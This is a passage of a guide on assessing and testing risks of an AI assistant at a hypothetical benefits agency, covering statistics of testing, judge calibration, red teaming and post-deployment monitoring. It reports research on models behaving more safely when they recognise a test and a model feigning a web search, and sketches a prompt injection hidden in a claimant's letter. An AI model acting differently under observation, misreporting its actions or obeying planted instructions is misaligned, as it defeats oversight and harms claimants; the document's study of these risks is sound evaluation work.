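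Multi-criteria scoring rates each risk on several criteria and adds the weighted scores. Suppose wrongful refusals score 8 out of 10 for hardship and 4 for legal exposure, while the leak scores 3 and 9. With 60% of the weight on hardship, refusals rank first by 6.4 to 5.4. With 60% on legal exposure, the leak ranks first by 6.6 to 5.6. The ranking depends on the weights, but anyone can see them and object. The UK government's toolkit lets teams weight scores by their importance to the organisation, which raises the question of who chooses the weights.

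For deciding what to test, the agency needs to know how much it would gain from further information. A second reader might prevent the harm from caseworkers who stop checking, at a cost of £90,000 a year. That is more than the expected loss of £70,000, so on present knowledge the agency wouldn't hire one. If a study could show for certain whether caseworkers were going to stop, the agency would hire the reader only when needed, one time in four. Its expected cost would fall to £22,500, so the study is worth up to

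£70,000 − £22,500 = £47,500.

A real study would be less certain, so it would be worth less. By contrast, measuring wrongful refusals more precisely is worth very little for the decision about displaying the full rule. Suppose displaying it costs £5,000 a year and prevents 60% of refusals. Even with only six refusals a year, the bottom of the experts' range, it saves £7,200, so the agency should display the rule without further study. The agency should therefore start by testing the other risk and fixing this one, which a single ranking would not have shown.

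Even a correct ranking doesn't tell the agency which controls to combine. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox shows that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. For example, displaying the full rule and adding a warning to each answer both fail if caseworkers don't read what is on the screen. The agency might do better to pair one of them with a lower-ranked measure that would still work in that case, such as a log for finding affected claimants.

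### The system's purpose and harm to outsiders

Robbins and colleagues want teams to rank risks by their effect on the system's mission. The main advantage is that the ranking then includes the harm of not using the system, which a list of the system's failures leaves out. Suppose caseworkers working from the rulebook alone used to wrongly refuse 30 claimants each year. The assistant's 20 wrongful refusals are then ten fewer, and an agency that withdrew it because of them would do more harm.

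But the mission belongs to the owner, while much of the harm may fall on other people. MITRE's severity scale has a single rating for damage to assets, operations, individuals, organisations and the nation. Under NIST's definitions, an organisation that can't perform one of its primary functions has suffered a High impact, but an individual's loss is High only if it involves death or life-threatening injury. If the agency came to rely on the assistant so heavily that a failure stopped it deciding claims, that failure could be ranked above a family losing its home. The manager would also set the tolerance for both losses, though she would bear neither personally.

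One remedy is to rate harm to outsiders separately and give it its own tolerance level. Jensen and colleagues report that several authors recommend different matrices for different kinds of consequence, such as injuries to staff and damage to property. They also relay advice not to use a risk's position on the matrix to decide whether it is tolerable, since the people rating it may lack information about costs and benefits. The agency has one budget, so it must still eventually weigh a day's lost work against a family's rent, but separate ratings oblige whoever makes that choice to make it openly.

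Separate ratings are also needed when a system helps people on average but harms some of them. Of the 30 claimants whom caseworkers used to refuse wrongly, perhaps five were self-employed. If the assistant handles the rules for self-employed people badly, 12 of the 20 claimants it leads caseworkers to refuse wrongly might be self-employed. The agency's total of wrongful refusals would then have fallen by a third, but the number of self-employed people wrongly refused would have more than doubled. The adviser from the claimants' charity may not think the lower total justifies that increase.

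## Evaluating risks by testing

The benefits agency now knows which risks to test first, but its figures, such as one wrongful refusal in 2,000 questions, are still guesses. To measure a risk, the agency has to state which event it will count, among which uses, and what result it would accept. For example, it might replace "Wrongful refusals: High" with "in the first offices, fewer than one question in 2,000 leads a caseworker to refuse a claimant who qualifies". Testers can then sample questions, count the wrongful refusals and report the rate with its margin of error.

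### Four levels of testing

Robbins and colleagues want a test plan to cover the AI algorithm, the integrated system, the system with its users, and the system in operation.

| Level | A test at the agency | What only this level can show |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Give the language model 500 questions, each with the correct rule | Whether the model misreads a rule that testers have supplied |
| Integrated system | Put 1,000 questions to the complete assistant | Whether the rulebook, search and model together produce the right answer |
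| System with its users | Give caseworkers practice claims, some with wrong answers | Whether caseworkers catch the assistant's mistakes |
| Operation | Decide a sample of real claims again | What happens under real workloads, after rule changes and over many months |

Testing at several levels also helps locate faults. Suppose the language model answers 99.7% of questions correctly when testers supply the right rule, but the complete assistant answers only 99% correctly. A better model could then reduce the error rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, because the other 0.7 points come from the rulebook or the search.

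The later levels cost more, because someone experienced has to decide each claim again to check whether the caseworker was right. They also take longer, because caseworkers may start checking less carefully only after months of use. A test in operation also exposes real claimants to errors, so the agency should start in a few offices and have a second person review refusals before they take effect.

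### Exploratory trials and conclusive tests

Paper mock-ups, which suit early development, need different rules from tests run before launch. In an exploratory trial, testers may change the questions, follow up anything odd and repair the assistant as they go. They learn how it fails, but its error rate means little because they chose questions likely to cause trouble. For a conclusive test, the agency fixes the version of the assistant, the method of drawing questions, the marking rules and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

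It also has to limit retries. Suppose the assistant isn't good enough but has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After each failure, the agency makes a small change that doesn't help and tests again with new questions. The chance that the assistant passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the old questions would be worse, because the developers would already have fixed the assistant to answer them.

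### How many tests the agency needs

Suppose testers follow n uses of the assistant from question to decision and see no wrongful refusals. If the true rate is p and the uses are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The agency wants this chance to be no more than 5% if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 or higher. That is what "95% confidence" means here. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 5,990.

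For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n ≈ 3/p. Therefore, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a bound known as the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound, and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 tests.

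The first offices ask 6,000 questions in about 37 working days. At 15 minutes per claim, an expert would need 1,500 hours to check the decisions. The assistant would also have to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If wrongful refusals really follow one question in 2,000, the agency should expect three in 6,000 uses. Even at one in 20,000, the agency has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. If it decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 9,500 tests.

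The manager's own tolerance is stricter still. She would accept less than one wrongful refusal a year, or 1 in 40,000 questions. Showing this would take 120,000 tests without a failure, as many as there are questions in three years.

A test run without failures is also weaker evidence than "95%" may make it seem. Kaur judges a result by comparing how likely it would be under two failure rates. Six thousand tests without a failure are 22% as likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 4,000. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should therefore still give the higher one an 18% probability. Whether that is low enough depends on the decision the agency has to make.

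All these figures are valid only if the tests are independent of one another. If testers write 600 questions and word each one in ten ways, the 6,000 results may contain little more information than 600 would.

### Testing the steps separately

In ordinary use, about 99 in 100 of the assistant's answers are right, so watching caseworkers at work rarely shows whether they would catch a wrong one. The agency can save effort by testing the assistant and the caseworkers separately. Testers check a sample of answers to find out how often the assistant is wrong. They then give caseworkers practice claims with wrong answers, mixed in with other claims so that nobody can guess which answers are wrong, and count the wrongful refusals.

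The target of 1 in 2,000 equals 1% × 5%, so the agency could aim to show that fewer than 1% of answers are materially wrong, and that caseworkers wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of claims when the answer is wrong. Either conclusion could be mistaken, so each needs 97.5% confidence for the pair to reach 95%. If no test fails, this takes 368 answers and 72 practice claims with wrong answers, a total of 440 tests instead of 5,990.

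If the experts are right, testers might find ten wrong answers in 1,000, and ten wrongful refusals among 200 practice claims with wrong answers. These 1,200 tests would give an estimated rate of 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Following 1,200 ordinary uses from start to finish would produce 0.6 wrongful refusals on average, too few for a useful estimate.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the two kinds of mistake are independent, but a rule change could make both more common at once. Suppose one question in ten comes during a busy period after such a change. In those periods, 5.5% of answers are wrong, and caseworkers wrongly refuse 23% of claims with wrong answers. At other times, the figures are 0.5% and 3%. Averaged over all questions, they are still 1% and 5%, but the true rate of wrongful refusals is

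0.1 × 0.055 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.0014,

or 56 a year instead of 20. The agency would discover this only if it tested both steps in busy periods as well as quiet ones. It should also build the practice claims from the assistant's real mistakes, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson (Leveson later developed STPA) ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent.

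Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also calculated how much this assumption of independence can affect the estimated risk. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and run once a second, independence implies that two will fail together about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, the chance that the system fails in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

### Failures too rare to test for

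Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible test could confirm their reliability. Butler and Finelli consider software that is allowed to fail in only one out of a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

Engineers could instead repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, successive repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

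They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. A system with one input a month might need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The agency's assistant can also answer thousands of questions overnight, but somebody still has to mark the answers.

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to learn more from each test of a language model. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer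 to 74% of them.

To avoid making 10,000 attempts, the team alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as only a hundredth of one. The estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × Σ [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x),

where the altered model has produced k answers x, p(x) and q(x) are the original and altered models' probabilities of producing x, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

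This method needs access to a model's internals, so the agency probably couldn't use it with a supplier's closed model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a second model as a stand-in. It estimates how often models produce answers that use excessive computing resources.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how likely the riskiest of many future requests is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimate this probability, p, for each test request and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

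When the team used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The team extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test, which an agency could not assume if it opened its assistant to the public.

Other researchers are trying to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. Assuming independence can cause errors here too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that treating a model's internal signals as independent mostly leads to overestimating the probability of rare events. All these methods require testers to define the failure in advance, so they are unlikely to reveal kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of.

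### Whether the test measures the right thing

A large sample doesn't help if testers count the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread gaps in their construct validity. At the agency, testers might measure whether caseworkers check answers by counting how often they open the cited page. The software can easily record this, but a caseworker can open a page without reading it. Testing caseworkers on practice claims with wrong answers is more work but comes closer to measuring whether they check.

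Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find a similar problem in the "attack success rates" that red teams report. They argue that two test results are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. Suppose an attack works on 2% of attempts. A team that tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 2%. A team that makes 50 independent attempts per request, and counts the request as a success if any attempt works, will report about 64%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who compared them could easily choose the less safe system.

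Test questions also have to resemble the ones people will ask. Suppose 20% of caseworkers' questions concern self-employed claimants, and the assistant gets 4% of those wrong but only 0.25% of the others. Its overall error rate is 1%. If only 5% of the test questions concern self-employed claimants, testers will measure an error rate of about 0.44%. Ready-made test sets are unlikely to match an agency's mix of questions, and companies in a Singapore pilot rarely used them except to test for offensive or unsafe content, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

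Testers can get realistic questions by reusing old ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in the ways they were tracking. They compared the results with what happened after release.

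When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted 92% of the time whether it would rise or fall. Predictions from prompts chosen because they had caused problems before were correct only 54% of the time.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they think engineers can fix.

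The agency could replay questions from the first offices whenever its supplier updates the model, provided it has stored them and protected claimants' details. The 40,000 questions from a year would be enough to notice a change in common errors, but not to learn much about rare ones. Even if OpenAI replayed a million conversations, it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

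### Whether the model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues also had a model sort conversations into tests and real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, depending on the type, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. For replays of real conversations, the share labelled as tests and two other measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real use.

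Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the model refused a set of 52 prompts 63.3% of the time when it remarked that it might be in a test and 36.3% of the time when it didn't. If recognising the test caused the extra refusals, the model would look safer in tests than it is in use. But the most blatantly harmful requests may also look most like tests, in which case the model might have refused them anyway.

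Researchers can check this by inserting such remarks into a model's reasoning or removing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that found little effect in several open-weight models and another that found more refusals in Kimi K2.5.

A model's remarks may not be a reliable guide either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model that has learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions, because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

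For the benefits assistant, the agency can reduce the problem by testing with caseworkers' real questions. A bigger problem may be that caseworkers know when they are in a trial and may check answers more carefully than usual. The agency could instead insert wrong answers into their ordinary work, if they agree to this beforehand. It would need a reliable way to stop any affected decision before it reached a claimant.

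### Language models as judges

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many testers use a language model as a judge. The judge will flag some right answers (false alarms) and pass some wrong ones (misses). To correct for both, the agency needs a calibration set, meaning answers that both people and the judge have marked.

Let s be the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, a the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, and w the true share of wrong answers. The judge will flag a share f of all answers, where

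f = s × w + a × (1 − w), and therefore w = (f − a) ÷ (s − a).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an equivalent formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Suppose the judge flags 90 of the 100 wrong answers in the calibration set and 20 of the 1,000 right ones, so that s = 0.90 and a = 0.02. It then marks 10,000 new answers and flags 288. The uncorrected error rate is 2.88%, but the corrected rate is

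(0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%.

Most of the flags, 198 of the 288, are false alarms.

The corrected figure is still uncertain, because the agency has only estimated s and a. If it marked n new answers with the judge, and the calibration set contained m₁ wrong answers and m₂ right ones, the variance of w is about

[f(1 − f)/n + w² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − w)² × a(1 − a)/m₂] ÷ (s − a)².

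In this example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, and the 95% range for w runs from almost zero to about 2%. If people had marked 1,100 randomly chosen answers themselves, the range would have been about 0.4% to 1.6%.

Lee and colleagues likewise found that a calibrated judge has the biggest advantage over human marking when about half of the answers are right. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tried would have given a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to give a more precise result.

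When errors are rare, the judge is more useful as a filter. People could check all 288 flagged answers to find the 90 that are wrong, then mark 500 of the 9,712 unflagged answers. If they found no errors in that sample, the rule of three would put the error rate among unflagged answers below 0.6%, or at most about 58 answers. The agency could then be 95% confident that between 90 and 148 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, after marking only 788 by hand. It would also have 90 mistakes to use in practice claims.

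All of this relies on people marking answers correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if they don't, the calibration measures how often the judge agrees with them instead of how often it is right. Testers can correct for known human error rates if people and the judge make mistakes independently, but both may overlook the same exception in a long rule. The judge's error rates must also be the same on new answers as on the calibration set. If the agency calibrates the judge on blatant mistakes, the judge will probably miss more of the subtle ones than expected.

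### What red teaming establishes

Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, even one that thousands of ordinary questions might never reveal. If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction in a doctored letter, and a colleague can repeat the result, the agency knows it has a weakness to fix.

The agency still doesn't know how often this will happen in use. If 30 of 50 doctored letters succeed, that 60% success rate applies to letters the testers wrote. If one real letter in 10,000 contained a similar instruction, and those instructions worked equally well, the attack would succeed with six letters in 100,000. But nobody has measured how many claimants would try this, and that number could rise quickly if a successful wording appeared online.

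Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Kaur shows that their value as evidence depends on how much the attack's chance of success differs between a safe system and an unsafe one. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence at all. A red team therefore can't show that its attacks are a good test just by reporting that they usually succeed.

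After repairing the weakness, the agency might send the same 50 letters again and find that only two succeed. The repair works against those letters, but the developers may have designed it around them. A better test would use new letters written by people who know how the repair works and are trying to get around it.

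## Managing risks before and after deployment

Suppose testing confirms the experts' guesses, and the assistant's mistakes will lead caseworkers in the first offices to wrongly refuse about 20 claimants a year. The agency's manager would tolerate less than one. She has to decide what to do about the difference before launch, then check afterwards whether that decision still makes sense as the rules, the software and the staff change.

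### Four ways to respond

Robbins and colleagues take their list of risk responses from NIST's guide *Managing Information Security Risk*. An organisation can avoid a risk by giving up or rearranging the activity that causes it, or reduce the risk by adding controls. It can share or transfer the risk by passing some or all of the responsibility or liability to another organisation. It can also accept the risk and go ahead knowing that the harm may happen.

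The agency could avoid some wrongful refusals by having the assistant decline questions about self-employed claimants. It could reduce them by showing the full text of the cited rule beside each answer. It could share responsibility by having the supplier's staff keep the rulebook up to date. If it launches the assistant unchanged, it accepts all 20 wrongful refusals.

The agency might transfer the risk by having the supplier pay £2,000 for each wrongful refusal. It would recover up to £40,000 a year, but 20 households would still go without their money. As *Managing Information Security Risk* explains, transferring a risk reduces neither the likelihood of a harmful event nor the harm it does. The payments might give the supplier a reason to make fewer mistakes, but only if somebody discovers the mistakes, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Public bodies also have less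 scope to transfer risk, because legislation or policy usually fixes their liability, and they generally can't buy insurance. A notice telling claimants to check decisions for themselves would transfer the risk to the people least able to bear it.

### Why removing a hazard comes first

Safety engineers rank controls by how reliably they work. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), the US military's system safety standard, lists them from most to least effective.

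| Type of control | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design | The assistant searches the official database of rules in force, so no separate copy can go out of date |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | The assistant quotes rules instead of paraphrasing them |
| Add a safety feature | Software removes repealed pages every night |
| Add a warning | A banner appears when a cited rule has changed in the past month |
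| Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Managers tell caseworkers to read every cited rule |

If the agency has no separate copy of the rulebook, nobody has to remember to update it. The nightly check also works without anyone's attention, but it can fail. A banner helps only if a caseworker notices and acts on it. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide for US defence buyers, lists human error as a weakness of both warnings and training, and staff turnover as another weakness of training. Under the military standard, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone. They also can't classify a hazard as eliminated just because people have learned to be careful.

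The order is a guide to where to look first, but a particular control may be less effective than its rank suggests. A new design can bring new hazards. For example, the official database might be offline on the morning the rates change. AI safeguards also make mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial figures in AI-written drafts. When it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught about a third of the planted errors, which was twice what a random lookup would have caught but far too few to make it a dependable safeguard.

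### Human review as a control

A caseworker's check of the assistant's answer depends on instructions, training and attention, so it belongs near the bottom of the list. Many organisations still rely on people as their main safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

The figure of 20 wrongful refusals a year is based on the assumption that caseworkers miss 10% of the assistant's wrong answers. If the assistant becomes more accurate, they may trust it more and check its answers less, so halving its error rate reduces wrongful refusals only if the share of wrong answers they miss stays below 20%.

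A trial with caseworkers suggests that 10% may be optimistic even at the start. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits difficult questions about US food benefits. Of these, 94 saw a chatbot's suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, and 31 saw none. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without the chatbot were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers answered correctly on their own. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04).

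The agency's caseworkers might do better than the trial's participants because they have fewer benefit programmes to know and can open the cited rule, whereas Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up. But the trial lasted only 45 questions, so it can't show how checking changes over many months. Participants were about equally willing to agree with good and bad chatbots, and this did not change significantly during the trial.

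The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of extra work is a reason to put the full rule on the screen instead of behind a link.

Making caseworkers more suspicious of all the assistant's answers could backfire. In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got 35% of the hard questions wrong, because they often rejected the suggestions. The agency's assistant gives 39,600 right answers a year. If a warning led caseworkers to reject an extra 1% of those, they would lose 396 right answers and accept at most 40 fewer wrong ones.

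A more targeted method is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, though *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people rate such designs less favourably. The agency could require this step only when a caseworker is about to refuse a claim.

None of this helps when the assistant leaves something out, because the caseworker has no statement to check. If the assistant never mentions a disability supplement, the caseworker may not think of one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a related problem in US food benefits, where AI flags suspected errors for people to correct. When the AI detected only 60% of the errors it could in principle find, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which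 also finds errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25. The simulation assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see, but nobody has measured that share.

Human review also depends on having enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which runs the food benefits programme. A budget cut can therefore weaken human review even if the software stays the same.

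### Working out the residual risk

The agency displays the full rule and confirms in new tests that caseworkers then miss 4% of wrong answers instead of 10%. That leaves eight wrongful refusals a year, but the manager would accept less than one. To meet that limit through review alone, caseworkers would have to miss fewer than one wrong answer in 200, and the trials gave no evidence that people can do this. The agency has four choices left.

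| Choice | Expected wrongful refusals a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk openly | 8 | Exceeds the manager's tolerance |
| Restrict use to claimants who aren't self-employed | About 8 | Caseworkers lose help with the hardest rules |
| Add a second reader for every refusal | 0.8 | Costs £90,000 a year |
| Do not deploy the assistant | 30 | Caseworkers make more mistakes without it |

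Restricting use achieves little here because caseworkers also make mistakes. If 12 of the original 20 wrongful refusals involved self-employed people, about five of the remaining eight would too. Declining their questions would prevent those five, but caseworkers working alone used to wrongly refuse about five self-employed claimants a year, so the total would stay at about eight. If the agency had not displayed the rule, the same restriction would have cut the total from 20 to 13.

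The figure for the second reader assumes that they decide each claim without seeing the assistant's answer and catch 90% of the wrongful refusals. A reader who sees the same plausible answer would probably catch fewer. Even an average of 0.8 wrongful refusals a year means at least one in about 55% of years.

The reader would prevent 7.2 wrongful refusals a year at a cost of £12,500 each, but the agency values the harm of one at £2,000. At that value, the reader is worth hiring only if wrongful refusals reach 50 a year, which would happen if caseworkers missed 25% of wrong answers. The agency could therefore accept eight wrongful refusals a year for now and commit to hiring a reader if the share of missed errors reaches 25%. Someone who thinks £2,000 is too little for a family's lost rent would hire the reader sooner.

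### Who may accept a risk that falls on others

The manager can accept a risk of wasted staff time on the agency's behalf. The risk of a wrongful refusal is different, because the claimant would suffer from it. Under the military standard that Gill describes, a designated authority has to accept a risk before the system exposes anyone to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also formally agree. This agreement protects soldiers who operate a weapon, but the assistant's users are caseworkers, so their representative would not speak for claimants.

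US federal agencies must follow minimum practices when they use AI that has a large effect on people. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists some of these, including human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies must stop or pause uses that don't comply. They can waive a requirement, but they must disclose the waiver publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

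How much protection an AI policy's requirements give depends on who can waive them. The Department of Homeland Security's updated policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even for prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One official inside the department can therefore accept a risk for people who have no say.

For the benefits agency, the board or minister legally responsible for payments should make the decision. They should apply the organisation's risk tolerance rather than their own, as *Managing Information Security Risk* requires of officials who accept residual risk. They should hear from claimants' representatives before deciding, and publish the expected number of wrongful refusals with the reasons for accepting it. Accepting an error rate doesn't remove anyone's entitlement, so the agency still has to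 correct every wrongful refusal it finds.

### Six protocols for life after deployment

The accepted figure of eight applies to one version of the assistant, one set of rules and one group of caseworkers. To keep such figures up to date, Robbins and colleagues include six protocols in the assurance plan.

| Protocol | Example of a trigger | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and communication | A new manager takes over | She reads which risks the board accepted and why |
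| Configuration management | The supplier silently updates its language model | Staff compare the running version with the approved one, and restore the old one if they can |
| Change management | A new law alters how savings affect a claim | Testers and policy staff decide which assessments to repeat before it takes effect |
| Issue management | A caseworker reports an answer based on a repealed page | A named person removes the page, traces affected claims and confirms the repair by a deadline |
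| System monitoring | Caseworkers miss four of 20 planted errors in a month | The manager investigates and prepares to hire the second reader |
| Verification and validation | The supplier delivers a repaired version | Testers check it against the requirements and repeat the practice claims |

MITRE's team drafted protocols like these for its hospital robot but did not put them into practice, so the pilot provides no evidence of how well they work.

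To notice a silent update, the agency first needs a record of what it approved, including the model's version, its standing instructions, the search settings and the date of the rulebook. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version. If this one doesn't, staff could ask the assistant the same 50 questions every morning and investigate if the answers change more than usual. The agency's contract could also require the supplier to announce updates. Public buyers are starting to use contract terms written for AI. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US government's purchasing agency set such rules to take effect on 19 October 2026.

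Monitoring has to cover people as well as software. Suppose the agency plants 20 wrong answers a month in caseworkers' ordinary work. If caseworkers still miss 4% of these, they will miss four or more in less than 1% of months. If they now miss 25%, that will happen in about 77% of months. The agency then has a 95% chance of noticing the change within two months, much sooner than if it waited for appeals.

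The agency also needs to count how often caseworkers use the assistant. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of a real benefits chatbot. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, and use declined over time. If use halved at the agency, wrongful refusals caused by the assistant would also roughly halve, even if neither the assistant nor the checking had improved.

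Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US Defense Department toolkit, also lists the loss of human skill as something to monitor. The agency could give caseworkers a few claims each quarter to decide without the assistant. If their accuracy fell, the old figure of 30 wrongful refusals a year without the assistant would no longer be a fair comparison.

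### Which changes reopen the process

For a small change, the agency can run a regression test, putting a fixed set of questions to the new version and comparing the results with those from the old version. It should return to the assurance process if the change could cause a new kind of harm, affect new people or undermine an assumption behind the decision to accept the risk.

| Change | Response |
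|---|---|
| The supplier repairs a broken citation link | Regression test |
| The annual rates rise but the rules stay the same | Regression test with updated answers |
| The supplier replaces the language model | Regression test, then new practice claims if the number or kind of errors has changed |
| A new law changes who qualifies | Reopen the process for the affected rules |
| Every office gets the assistant | Estimate the risk again and ask the board to accept the new figure |
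| Claimants get direct access | Repeat all four steps |

A new model may need practice claims even if it makes fewer errors, because its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Using the software in every office would not change it, but 250,000 questions a year would produce about 50 wrongful refusals instead of the eight the board accepted.

Reopening the process doesn't always require starting again. *Managing Information Security Risk* distinguishes an incremental assessment, which considers only new information, from a differential one, which considers how a change affects the overall risk. After a change to the savings rule, the agency could test questions about savings and then recalculate the overall risk.

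A regression test can miss a decline if testers look only at the overall score. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* contains 459 question scenarios about US food benefits, with marking guides that policy experts validated. On that many questions, an assistant with a 1% error rate would make between four and five mistakes on average. If the agency raised an alarm at nine mistakes, it would miss a doubling of the error rate about 43% of the time. Testers are more likely to catch a decline if they compare the versions question by question and examine every answer that used to be right and is now wrong. They also have to update the expected answers whenever the law changes, or the test will count answers based on the old rule as correct.

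### When the assistant becomes an agent

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software. The agency might let the assistant look up claimants' records at first, then request documents, and later change payments. With each new permission, the same mistake can do more damage. For example, an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter could cause an assistant that only answers questions to mislead a caseworker, but an assistant that can edit records might change a payment before anyone reads the letter.

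An agent's configuration record has to list its tools and permissions as well as its model. Giving the agent permission to change a payment should reopen the risk assessment process, but a change to the layout of records it already reads probably needs only a regression test.

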